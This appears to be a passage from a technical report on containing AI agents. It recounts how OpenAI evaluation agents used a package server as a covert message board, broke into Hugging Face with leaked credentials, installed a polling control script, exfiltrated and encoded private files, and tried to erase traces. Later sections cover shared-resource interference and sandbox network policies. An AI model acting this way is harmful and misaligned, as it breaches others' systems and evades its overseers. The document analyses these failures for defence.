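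Making the server read-only for agents would have stopped the notes in files and the directory names. It might not have stopped the board that agents made by requesting invented pages, because the server itself wrote those names into its cache. To close that channel as well, OpenAI could have given each run its own copy of a fixed collection of packages, on a server with no internet connection. Agents could not then have relayed requests through the server or left anything on it for other runs. The drawback is that agents could not have obtained packages missing from the collection, and they had started probing the server when something they needed was unavailable.

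These measures might well have worked, but they all change a service outside the sandbox. If OpenAI had replaced its containers with the strongest sandbox on the market but connected it to the same server, agents could still have used that server as a message board.

JFrog, which has its own interest in how people understand the incident, emphasised in a July 2026 statement how quickly it had developed and released fixes. The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes JFrog's chief technology officer, Yoav Landman, who called a flaw that a model finds and that then goes unfixed for weeks "a gift to attackers." Quick fixes protect JFrog's other customers, but they could not have protected OpenAI, because its own agents discovered the flaws and used them before any fix existed.

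Other Artifactory users were still exposed after installing the July fixes. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) describes another flaw that lets an attacker bypass the login, and the affected versions include the July release that contained the fixes. Kovacs (2026), in *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild*, reports that attackers began to exploit it within days of its disclosure. Operators who had updated promptly in July had to update again about a month later.

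## The intrusion into Hugging Face: remote effects that outlast the sandbox

OpenAI could rebuild and later remove its package server because it owned the server, but it did not have that control over what its agents did once they got online. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, the agents broke into Hugging Face and left programs, copies of files and stolen credentials on computers belonging to several other organisations.

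OpenAI and Hugging Face have each given an account of the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, is a technical timeline. Its summary, reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes about 17,600 actions reconstructed from Hugging Face's own logs and from logs on an outside machine the agents had used. OpenAI could also study the agents' transcripts. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account, so the two are not fully independent.

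### From exposed tokens to production clusters

The first recovered action took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. By 04:01 the agents had full control of a container belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. An unknown party had set up an application in the container for CyberGym, another test of hacking skill, and the application accepted requests without a login. The agents used this container as a base for the whole campaign.

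The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions to their tasks. On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the credentials on the agents' message board. The credentials were valid, as at PocketOS, but here they belonged to strangers.

Hugging Face runs programs called workers that process the datasets its users upload. On Saturday 11 July an agent published a dataset that made a worker return files from the machine it ran on, including credentials for the production environment. Later that day, agents used a second flaw to run their own commands on a worker. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and took full control of at least one production machine.

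From there, the agents relied largely on credentials they found along the way. One belonged to a tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters of machines. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, explains that a configuration error had given this credential administrator rights on several internal clusters. OpenAI reports that the agents gained administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and created a container in another with access to its host's files. The agents went from a single worker to this level of access in less than 13 hours.

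On 12 July the agents copied private benchmark files, including a 731 MB file they downloaded through the Modal customer's container. The next day they changed a private code repository and opened a draft pull request, which triggered an automatic job that ran their code. The pull request was closed without being merged. The agents downloaded four private code repositories over the course of the campaign.

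Hugging Face cut the agents' access on 13 July, and the last recovered action is from 14:14 UTC that day. A later correction to the timeline, noted in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, puts the campaign at about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face.

### Programs and files on other people's machines

To control the workers without a direct connection, the agents installed a script that fetched a command file every five seconds from a Hugging Face dataset, which was public at the time. The script ran any new commands and uploaded the results to the same dataset. Workers normally read datasets, so this traffic probably looked less suspicious than a connection to an unknown server would have.

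A script on this schedule makes 17,280 requests a day on each worker without needing a decision by an agent. Other runs could also use the results without accessing the workers. On the evening of 11 July, a separate evaluation run read four result files from the public dataset, which contained information from Hugging Face's workers, cloud accounts and database.

The agents used the Modal customer's container to forward requests, query outside services with exposed credentials and publish results. They also enrolled it in Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which connects the company's own devices. According to noze, the agents could then reach 181 enrolled devices.

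The agents took over one customer's container and stayed inside it, which is consistent with Modal's statement that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way".

The agents stored much of their material in a third party's account on a service that stores software files. OpenAI does not name the service and calls it Organization 1. By 9 July the agents had a publicly exposed credential for the account. Until 13 July they used the account to store stolen credentials, replies from Hugging Face's systems and attack files, including one they used against OpenAI's own package server.

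### If OpenAI had deleted every sandbox

If OpenAI had deleted all its sandboxes on the evening of 12 July and started no new ones, the agents would have had no tools left for sending commands. But their earlier work would have remained on machines that OpenAI did not own.

| Effect | Where it was | After the deletion | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New commands from the agents | OpenAI's sandboxes | Stop | OpenAI |
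| Control script | Hugging Face's workers | Keeps checking for commands every five seconds | Hugging Face |
| Stolen Hugging Face credentials | Message board, Organization 1 account, public web pages | Still valid | Hugging Face, by revoking them |
| Stored attack files | Organization 1 user's account | Still available | The user or Organization 1 |
| Relay | Modal customer's container | Still open to anyone who finds it | The customer or Modal |
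| The relay's VPN membership | Hugging Face's network | Still valid | Hugging Face |
| Private files in public datasets | Hugging Face's platform | Still available to download | Hugging Face, except for copies already taken |

The control script would have had no new commands to run, but anyone who could write to the dataset could still have taken over the workers. A later agent might have done so, just as agents on 19 July reused a signing key that earlier runs had left on OpenAI's package server. Noze also describes self-restarting processes on eleven Hugging Face machines. These processes would have kept running too.

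The agents may also have looked for a substitute for OpenAI's model. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation published by Swarm traces on 25 September, reports that the agents tried to query other language models through Hugging Face. In principle, a script on an outside machine could use such a model to generate its next commands after OpenAI had stopped every run.

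As long as a stolen credential is valid, a single surviving copy is dangerous, so deleting copies works only if someone finds them all. Revoking the credential at the service that accepts it makes every copy useless at once, including those nobody has found.

In Swarm traces, researchers report finding attack code containing Hugging Face credentials on the pages of a link-shortening service, where it had been public for more than two months. At first the agents could only load web pages, but this was enough to create almost a million short links, each storing a fragment of text and the address of the next fragment. When the researchers contacted Hugging Face on 21 September, the company recognised the code but had not known about this set of links. Hugging Face had revoked the credentials in July, but it asked the researchers to remove details of its internal systems before publishing because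 it could not revoke those.

### A week between containment and recognition

Hugging Face contained the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, and before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved.

| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Agents enter its production systems | Has not connected its evaluations to any outside intrusion |
| 13 | Cuts the agents' access | Still unaware of the intrusion |
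| 16 | Publishes its first disclosure | Has no known link to the incident |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the incident affected its data |
| 19 | | Receives an alert about its package server and begins to stop the evaluation |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 | | Discloses its role publicly |

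Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model powered it. The agents used other people's infrastructure, which made their source harder to identify. Hugging Face could block an address or close an account, but it did not know whom to ask to stop the runs.

OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned its own package server, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. Staff then searched the Organization 1 account, found Hugging Face credentials there and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it learned that the credentials had already been revoked. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation.

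From 13 to 19 July, the agents no longer had access to Hugging Face, but OpenAI had not stopped the evaluation that produced them. During that time they could have looked for another way in or for another target, and Hugging Face could not have prevented this, however well it responded. The published record does not include a second intrusion into Hugging Face in those days.

Hugging Face's detection was also slower than it could have been. According to noze, several security tools produced warning signs during the attack, but nobody connected them or gave them a high enough priority. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

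### Remedies on each side

Only Hugging Face could repair its systems. It closed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the agents' programs, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. OpenAI might technically have used the stolen credentials to remove the control scripts, but that would have been another unauthorised entry and could have destroyed evidence.

Before Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials, it had to find out which ones the agents had seen. Its controls blocked 84 operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the agents read one object that contained 136 keys. They had also encoded much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after it worked out the encoding. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials found in the plain search, most of the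 known stolen ones would have stayed valid.

Hugging Face also began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution, which does not require knowing every secret that was stolen. It had to replace a stolen signing key because anyone with the key could keep making new tokens, as was the case on OpenAI's package server.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models for its log analysis, but they refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

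OpenAI acted on the source of the commands. It stopped the evaluation, and by 23 July it had shut down the known workloads that used the research model's family. Two days later it stopped all training and inference with that model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic. Hugging Face could not have taken any of these steps, even with a complete understanding of the attack.

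OpenAI also held evidence that nobody else had, including the transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Deleting everything at the first alert would have stopped the agents but might have hidden what they had done. The Organization 1 files, for example, led OpenAI to Hugging Face, and OpenAI arranged to preserve the files before removing them from public view. Hugging Face recovered logs from the Modal customer's container while working to stop the intrusion. Swarm traces reports that the agents tried to delete traces of their work, so it helped that several parties held copies.

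Other people had to act too. The user of the Organization 1 account needed a new credential, and the Modal customer had to close an unsecured application. Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

### Private data after somebody has read it

Hugging Face lost secrecy rather than data, almost the opposite of what happened at PocketOS. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Forlini that the agents had made every destructive request to the cloud provider in a test mode that simulates the action. Hugging Face still had its data, so there was nothing to restore from a backup.

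Hugging Face identified five customer datasets that the agents had read. It first said that these contained challenge solutions, then corrected this on 30 July to say that their names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents also read an internal database, records of dataset searches and the four private code repositories.

Some of the reassuring findings are narrower than they sound. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its database, but OpenAI reports that the control script uploaded limited database results to a public dataset. According to Noze's summary, a review found no unauthorised commits or branches, but OpenAI describes a changed private repository and a branch that was later deleted. Dubach's wording, that no unauthorised change shipped to users, fits both accounts.

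At least one outside company made its own copy of stolen material. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat-intelligence team describes two public repositories that the agents used for storage. The team's monitoring system automatically listed 544 objects in them and retrieved 510, including stolen files with their contents largely intact. The uploads spanned less than nine hours on 11 and 12 July. Other automatic systems may also have collected the files without their operators announcing it.

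The agents encrypted some files before publishing them, including a private 16 MB CyberGym archive, which they then split into five parts and uploaded to a public dataset. But Swarm traces found that the agents had published keys to some of their encrypted material elsewhere in the same collection of links, so encryption alone does not show that the stolen files stayed private.

Hugging Face can replace a stolen password so that the old one no longer works, but anyone who has learned how its code works will still know. Hugging Face can rewrite the code, and the developers of a benchmark can write new tasks. Both steps would make the stolen copies less useful, but neither would reveal who has them. Even careful investigators can make more copies, because preserving evidence of a theft can mean preserving the stolen data.

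### Other victims, costs and liability

In a 28 July update, OpenAI said its models had broken into four accounts on four outside services, according to Forlini. The company promised to notify the services' owners and said it had found nothing else as severe as the intrusion into Hugging Face. In its August report, OpenAI described the Organization 1 account as the most notable of the other cases and reported finding no effect on that service beyond the use of the account.

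Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for its costs, but it mentions employees working around the clock, outside forensic specialists, and a broad replacement of credentials. Users also had to check their accounts. Some of this work would have been necessary even if the agents had read nothing of value, because Hugging Face could not know that in advance.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Schneier asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program, and describes both as experiments that escaped the lab. But Robert Morris deliberately released a program designed to enter other people's computers. OpenAI says its agents' actions were unintended, so a prosecutor would probably find it harder to prove the intent that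 the law requires.

CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to demand more details. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed the company on 24 August.

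## Parallel agents that share machines, quotas and stored files

The agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited flaws and used stolen credentials, and agents deliberately left messages on OpenAI's package server and on GitHub. Agents can also interfere with other runs while doing ordinary work, because operators save money by having many sandboxes share machines, accounts and stored files.

### Memory on a shared machine

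A container's memory settings specify a guaranteed allocation, which the machine reserves for the container, and a hard limit, at which the machine kills it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how such settings affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. It compared six configurations using the same model, harness and tasks. The strictest used the benchmark's recommended resources as both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit.

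| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended resources as guarantee and limit | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended resources | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

When agents had up to three times the recommended resources, the extra memory mainly prevented crashes, and most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because agents could use memory-intensive methods, such as installing large libraries.

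Anthropic found that five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points on SWE-bench, where agents fix real software bugs. It ran each problem ten times to detect this difference. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on a version of SWE-bench vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points by chance, so comparing single runs could easily miss an effect this small.

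Anthropic changed each container's own settings but did not measure competition for memory between containers, so the 6 points do not show how much that competition affects results. But when a container's memory limit is above its guaranteed amount, it can use the extra memory only if other containers on the machine are not using it. Anthropic recommends leaving a gap between the guarantee and the limit, which prevents needless crashes but can make one run's result depend on the others.

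Operators have a strong reason to let agents compete for memory. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured memory use in 144 coding tasks. They found that an agent's own software needs about 185 MB, but tests and installations can raise the total to 2–4 GB for a second or two. If an operator reserves 4 GB for each agent, a 128 GB machine has room for only 32, and over 90% of that memory can go to waste.

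Suppose the operator instead runs 100 agents like the most extreme one in the study, which used about 230 MB at rest and 4,060 MB at its peak. The machine runs out of memory when about 28 of them peak at once. Linux then kills a process to free memory, and that process may be in a different sandbox from the one that needed more. An agent whose process is killed can also lose the whole conversation it was working from.

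### Runs that found one another

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents control of a body on a simulated island for thirty hours, with no assigned task, to see whether they would play. In early runs without a sandbox, agents came across parallel runs and started interacting with them. Some read the simulator's source code, and some inferred from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment. The paper does not describe or count these interactions.

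The researchers then put each agent in a sandbox with its own view of the file system and no network access except to its simulated world. This hid the other runs' files and the source code. It also kept the runs independent, which the paper's comparison of thirteen agents requires.

The sandbox was enough here because each world contained only one agent. The simulator also supports worlds with several agents and a chat function. If Cloos and colleagues had put all thirteen agents in one such world, the agents could have talked to one another inside the same sandbox.

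### A skills store that outlives the sandbox

Docker, a company that makes container software, offers sandboxes for coding agents. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, the sandboxes cannot exchange network traffic directly, and users cannot change this. By default, however, they share a store of skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular kinds of work.

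As Docker's *Share agent skills* explains, a user can give a sandbox read-only access to the store, write access, or no access. Suppose sandbox A has write access and sandbox B has read-only access. A change can then pass from A to B as follows:

1. The user installs a skill for running a project's tests. The store is on the host, outside both sandboxes.
2. The agent in A needs a different test database for its task, so it edits the address in the skill's script.
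3. B reads the skill through a link to the store, so the edited script is available there immediately. Docker notes that a completely new skill would reach B only at its next start.
4. The agent in B runs the script and tests its code against the wrong database.
5. The user deletes A. The edited script stays in the store, and sandboxes that the user creates later can load it too.

Read-only access stops B from editing the skill but does not protect B from A's edit. A malicious edit would reach B the same way, and *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that current agents often fail to recognise attacks that arrive through compromised skills.

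Docker's current default is read-only access. An apparently older version of its instructions lists write access as the default from version 0.37.0. Upgrading the program does not change existing sandboxes, so any that users created under that default probably keep write access until someone recreates them. If every sandbox has read-only access, agents can no longer change one another's skills, but an update the user installs still reaches every agent at once.

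### One request limit for fifty sandboxes

Online services limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time. OpenAI sets these limits for each organisation and project, not for each user (*Rate limits*). GitHub allows each user 5,000 requests an hour across all their personal access tokens (*Rate limits for the REST API*), so sandboxes that use different tokens from the same user still share one quota.

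Suppose 50 sandboxes share an account limited to 1,000 requests a minute. Each agent normally sends 10 a minute, so together they use half the limit. One agent then writes a script that repeats a failed request without pausing. If each reply takes 20 milliseconds, the script sends 3,000 requests a minute, while the other 49 agents still send a total of 490.

If the service accepts the first 1,000 requests in each minute and refuses the rest, it accepts about 29% of the 3,490 that arrive. The other agents receive about 140 answers instead of 490, or 3 each instead of 10. With steady traffic, the quota lasts for the first 17 seconds of every minute, and then the service refuses everyone for 43 seconds. In general, if the loop sends *r* requests a minute and *r* is above 510, each of the others receives

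10 × 1,000 / (490 + *r*)

answers a minute. The result is worse if refused requests also count towards the limit, as they do at OpenAI. If the service counts every request from the previous 60 seconds, the loop alone keeps the count above 1,000, and the other agents receive nothing until it stops.

| Requests a minute from the looping agent | Answers for each other agent, if refused requests do not count | Answers for each other agent, if they do |
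|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 10 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 12,000 | 0.8 | 0 |

Limits on processor time and memory do not prevent this, because the script spends nearly all its time waiting for replies. If each request takes a millisecond of processor time, 3,000 requests a minute use 5% of one core. Zheng and colleagues measured agents using 8% to 13% on average, so a processor limit low enough to stop the loop would also stop ordinary work.

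*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports a real failure of this type, though without a runaway loop. The researchers started 11 coding agents on one account key, and three failed after dropped connections or a server error. Each had already processed about 45,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have saved all three, but do not report testing this.

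They then built a central queue that spaces out requests and retries the ones that fail. In a simulation with 50 requests a minute, all ten agents failed without the queue and one failed with it. The simulation probably exaggerates the danger, because its agents gave up at their first unrecoverable error, whereas OpenAI's official software libraries retry automatically. But if ten agents that retry separately are refused at the same time and wait equally long, their retries arrive together and exceed the limit again. OpenAI therefore advises adding a small random delay.

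Other customers' traffic can also affect a run. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because its model service responds more slowly when busy, but the company did not measure the effect.

### A shared test database

Suppose the 50 runs also share a test database, and each run resets it to its starting contents once an hour at a random moment. During a two-minute test in one run, the other 49 reset the database 49 × 2/60 ≈ 1.6 times on average. The probability that at least one reset interrupts the test is

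1 − e^(−1.6) ≈ 80%

The agent may then look for an error in code that is correct, as with the build cache in the online-shop example. A request quota would not prevent a reset, because a single command can be enough.

A shared database can also make a failed run look successful. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent succeeds if a reservation exists in the database at the end of the run, whatever the agent claims. If another run has made the same reservation in a shared database, the check passes even though this agent booked nothing. An operator is less likely to investigate a false pass than a crash.

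### One address for every sandbox

Operators often send the traffic of many sandboxes through one gateway, so all the requests come from a single internet address. Without a login, GitHub allows each address 60 requests an hour, which is about one for each of the 50 sandboxes. The looping script would use all 60 in just over a second. According to Docker, its public store of container images, Docker Hub, allows each address 100 downloads every six hours without a login, so each sandbox could download two images in that time.

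If a site blocks the gateway's address altogether, all 50 sandboxes behind it lose access. Deleting the sandbox that caused the block does not lift it, and a replacement behind the same gateway is blocked from its first request. The operator has to persuade the site's owner to remove the block, or switch to another address.

A block can also affect people who have nothing to do with the agents. Giotsas and Fayed point out in *One IP address, many users* that many security systems treat an address as one user, though hundreds or thousands of users may share it. Slides from the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025) report that addresses that internet providers share among customers are three times as likely to face rate limits, although their traffic looks no more automated. That finding concerns internet providers' customers, but an agent behind a company's shared gateway could get the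 company's employees blocked in the same way.

### Information in timing

Shared hardware can reveal what another sandbox is doing. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. A program can fill part of the cache with its own data, wait, and time how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read suggests that another program used that part of the cache and pushed the data out. After many measurements, the pattern of slow reads can expose a secret such as an encryption key. The other program does not have to cooperate, and a virtual machine does not prevent the leak if programs outside it use the same cache.

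A package server can leak information in a similar way. If the server stores each library after the first download, a library that arrives unusually fast has probably already been requested by another run.

### The cost of separating runs

An operator can prevent most of this interference by giving each run its own resources, but sharing them was cheaper.

| Shared resource | Separation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
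| Memory | Reserve each run's peak | Fewer runs per machine, with most memory idle |
| Processor cache | Run each sandbox on its own machine | Much more hardware |
| Request quota | Cap each sandbox, or give it its own account | Unused shares, or more keys and bills to manage |
| Internet address | Give each sandbox its own | More addresses to rent and manage |
| Package cache | Give each run its own | Repeated downloads |
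| Database | Give each run its own copy | More storage, memory and start-up time |
| Skills store | Turn sharing off | Separate installation in each sandbox |

A cap of 20 requests a minute per sandbox would have protected the other 49 agents from the loop. The operator has to enforce it at a gateway outside the sandboxes, where the agents cannot bypass it. But if only ten agents are active, they can use just 200 of the 1,000 requests available each minute. A central queue can give them the unused share, but agents then wait longer when traffic is heavy. Agyemang and colleagues built a queue that added less than 3 milliseconds of processing per request, though the simulated runs took longer overall because requests waited their turn. Separate OpenAI projects give each run its own limit, but the organisation's limit still applies to all the runs combined.

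Sandboxes with different IPv6 addresses can still share Docker Hub's limit against abuse. According to Docker, the limit treats all the addresses in a block known as a /64 as one.

Separate caches can make the address problem worse. The images that Zheng and colleagues used averaged 3.5 GB, so 50 runs that each download the same image transfer 175 GB instead of 3.5 GB. They also use half of Docker Hub's six-hour allowance for downloads without a login. A shared cache is better if a trusted program fills it before the runs start and agents can only read it. The runs then share one download and cannot alter each other's packages, and download times do not reveal what other runs have requested.

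Agents need to change the records in a test database, so a read-only copy is not enough. Giving 50 agents their own copies of a 2 GB database takes 100 GB. Some storage systems reduce this by keeping one fixed original and saving only each run's changes. This keeps each agent's records separate, but if all the copies run on one database server, a slow query from one agent can still delay the other 49.

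## Network rules in current agent sandboxes and what they can express

Separate accounts and databases keep agents from interfering with one another, but most agents still have to contact some outside hosts to install packages and deliver their work, and often to call a model. A network policy can distinguish wanted from unwanted requests only by details it can check.

Let v(*r*) stand for the details of a request *r* that the policy can check, such as the host and port. If two requests satisfy

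v(*r*₁) = v(*r*₂)

the policy must allow both or block both. A policy that checks only the host therefore treats a download from GitHub and an upload to it alike. The operator needs a policy that checks some detail in which the two requests differ.

Most of the useful details are in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most online services use. An HTTP request has a method, such as GET to fetch something or POST to submit something, and a path, which names the item on the host. It also has headers, which often carry the sender's key, and sometimes a body with more data. Encryption hides all of this from anyone between the sandbox and the host, although the host's name is usually still readable when the connection opens.

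To check a request's method or path, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate, which the operator has configured the sandbox to trust, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real host. Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that the cloud company Vercel decrypts traffic only for hosts whose rules require it. For other permitted hosts, Vercel's firewall reads the host name and forwards the traffic without decrypting it.

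### Five designs in late 2026

Docker runs its proxy on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox. According to Docker's *Local policy*, every outgoing TCP connection passes through the proxy, including web traffic and remote logins. Rules can name a host, an address or a port, and for HTTP also a method, path and query (the optional part of a web address after the path). These rules have become much more specific within a year. As of March 2026, Docker's *Network policies* described an experimental version that matched only hosts, addresses and ports and allowed the whole public internet by default.

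Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, lets operators write a network rule as a small program called an outbound handler. Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* explains that the handler runs on the same machine as the sandbox but outside it. The handler can inspect, change or refuse any HTTP request, so the operator can base the rule on anything the request contains.

NVIDIA's OpenShell can also check which program is making the connection. Its *Policy Schema Reference* describes rules that pair a list of programs with a list of hosts, and a connection must match both. For example, an operator can let `git` contact a code host while blocking the general download tool `curl`.

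GitLab, a code-hosting company, runs its agents as automatic jobs on a build machine. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, a component from Anthropic wraps the job and checks each request against a list of permitted domains. The list cannot include methods or paths.

Customers who use OpenAI's Agents API are responsible for the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises them to run the agent's code on isolated machines and allow traffic only to approved addresses, but they have to supply the firewall themselves.

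| Product | Where the check happens | What one rule can cover | What it can match | If the protection cannot start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes, local | Proxy on the developer's machine | One sandbox, one machine, a team or an organisation | Host, address, port, method, path, query | The network guides do not specify |
| Cloudflare | Handler outside the sandbox | One sandbox or a whole class of them | Host, address, and anything in an HTTP request | The guide does not specify |
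| NVIDIA OpenShell | Proxy with a policy engine | One sandbox or all | Host, port, method, path, query, program | Continues without file isolation by default; a strict setting stops it |
| GitLab | Wrapper around the job | A project, a group or a whole installation | Domain | Runs without restrictions unless an administrator requires the sandbox |
| OpenAI Agents API | The customer's own firewall | The customer decides | Depends on the firewall | The guide does not specify |

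A rule that covers every sandbox saves work and prevents any one developer from loosening the restrictions. Docker's *Organization governance* describes central rules that block everything an administrator has not allowed and override the permissions on developers' machines. GitLab's administrators can choose whether projects may add domains to the central list or only remove them. But applying the same rule to every sandbox does not isolate them from one another. If they may all write to the same code host, they can exchange messages there, as AISI's agents did.

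Rules can also combine in ways an operator doesn't expect. In Docker's system, a request goes through if at least one rule allows it and none forbids it. Docker's "Balanced" preset already allows common code hosts, so adding a rule that allows GET requests to one of them does not block other requests to that host. Docker's *Policy concepts* describes two ways to restrict access. An operator can allow only the chosen methods and paths, with no rule allowing the whole host, or keep the host rule and forbid particular methods.

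If a Cloudflare handler refuses everything except GET requests, an agent could still push code over SSH, the protocol for remote logins, which normally uses port 22. Handlers receive only web traffic, on ports 80 and 443, and Cloudflare's sandboxes have internet access by default. Turning off general internet access closes port 22 along with the others.

Moving a sandbox can also remove rules. Docker's *Manage cloud network policy* warns that rules a developer added locally do not carry over to Docker's cloud, where policies cannot check a request's method or path. A project that depends on read-only access to a host would lose that limit in the move.

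With OpenAI's service, some traffic bypasses the sandbox. Agents often use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. If the customer configures such a tool as remote, OpenAI's servers contact it directly. A firewall around the sandbox cannot block those requests, so the customer has to limit the tool's permissions.

### When the protection cannot start

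GitLab's sandbox needs certain operating-system permissions and a component that custom images may lack. If either is missing, the job runs anyway, with a warning in its log. The domain rules then don't apply, and the agent can contact anything the build machine can. GitLab made this choice so that jobs would keep working, but a developer's allowlist may therefore give no protection.

Administrators can require the sandbox, so that a job fails if the sandbox command is missing. The check only looks for a command with the right name, and a project that supplies its own image or set-up script controls what that command does. GitLab acknowledges that the requirement cannot guarantee isolation for such projects. It recommends a firewall on the build machine for jobs that might run without the sandbox. The firewall is also useful when the sandbox is running, because it does not depend on anything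 the project can change.

NVIDIA's OpenShell has a similar default for file restrictions. If the kernel lacks Landlock, a feature that restricts what a process may read and write, the sandbox starts without it and logs a warning. Under the strict setting, the sandbox won't start if Landlock is missing or any listed folder is inaccessible. NVIDIA considers the default right for most uses because a rule may name a folder that some images don't have. An operator could get most of the benefit of both settings by testing the image under the strict one before real use.

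### One request to a code host

Suppose the agent repairing the online shop's refunds needs a file from a private repository on GitHub. It sends this request to GitHub's programming interface, with a key in a header:

`GET /repos/shop/checkout/contents/refunds.py`

If the policy allows GitHub as a host, the agent can download its file, but it can also create a public repository and upload the shop's code to it. Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing a domain this broad permits access to everything on it, including material from other users. The policy would also have allowed Mythos 5's pull request to a stranger's project.

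Allowing only GET stops the agent from creating a repository or opening a pull request through this interface. The agent can still read every other private repository the key opens, such as the company's payroll code. A GET request can also change data on the server, because its effect depends on how the server handles it. On OpenAI's package server, agents left messages for one another by requesting pages with made-up names.

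A GET-only rule also blocks some reading. To copy a whole repository, `git` first sends a GET request for the list of branches, then a POST request to a path ending in `git-upload-pack`, and the server responds with the files. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, from an early version of OpenShell in March 2026, allows these two requests and leaves out the one for pushing. A rule based on the method alone could not allow fetching while blocking pushing, because both use POST.

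The operator can next restrict the agent to GET requests below one path, `/repos/shop/checkout/`, which blocks access to the payroll code. But the discussions attached to the refund code are under the same path, and staff may have pasted a customer's bank details into one of them. Narrowing the rule to the single file would block the discussions, but it would also block the code that calls the file, which the agent probably needs to find the error.

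In the finest-grained version, the operator also replaces the key with one that can only read this repository's code. GitHub itself then refuses requests for the discussions. But if a developer once left a password in the code, the agent can still read it and send it to any other host the policy allows.

The limited key also helps with requests that a path rule cannot tell apart. GitHub also has an interface based on the query language GraphQL, where every request is normally a POST to the same path and names the repository in the body. OpenShell can read the body and allow queries while blocking changes, but its rules cannot check which repository a query is about. GitHub can check the repository against the key's limits, because it must identify the repository to answer the query.

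Pushing the correction raises the same problem. The URL path of a git push contains the repository name, but the branch name is in the request body. A push that creates a new branch therefore has the same host, method and path as one that overwrites the main branch. A Cloudflare handler could in principle read the body and distinguish them, but the operator would have to write code to parse git's format. Protecting the main branch on GitHub is simpler, though a push to a permitted branch can still trigger the repository's automatic jobs.

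A rule for one program can let an agent bypass a restriction on another. NVIDIA's early default policy gave Claude Code and GitHub's command-line tool read-only access to GitHub's API. A separate entry for installing Python packages let the sandbox's Python interpreter contact the same host. The proxy did not inspect those connections, so the agent could send POST requests by running its own Python scripts. The scripts would still have needed a key with write access to GitHub, so a read-only key would have limited the damage.

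### Keys that an agent can use but not read

A credential broker keeps the key outside the sandbox and adds it to approved requests. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how this works:

1. The developer stores the real key on their own machine. The sandbox receives a placeholder.
2. The agent sends a request with the placeholder where the key would normally be.
3. The proxy checks whether the request is for a service that uses this key.
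4. If so, it overwrites the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

Placeholders mainly help by limiting the damage when something goes wrong. The keys that agents stole from Hugging Face worked from any machine until the company revoked them. An agent that has only a placeholder cannot publish the key or leave it for a later run. It can use the key only through the proxy, and only until the operator deletes the sandbox.

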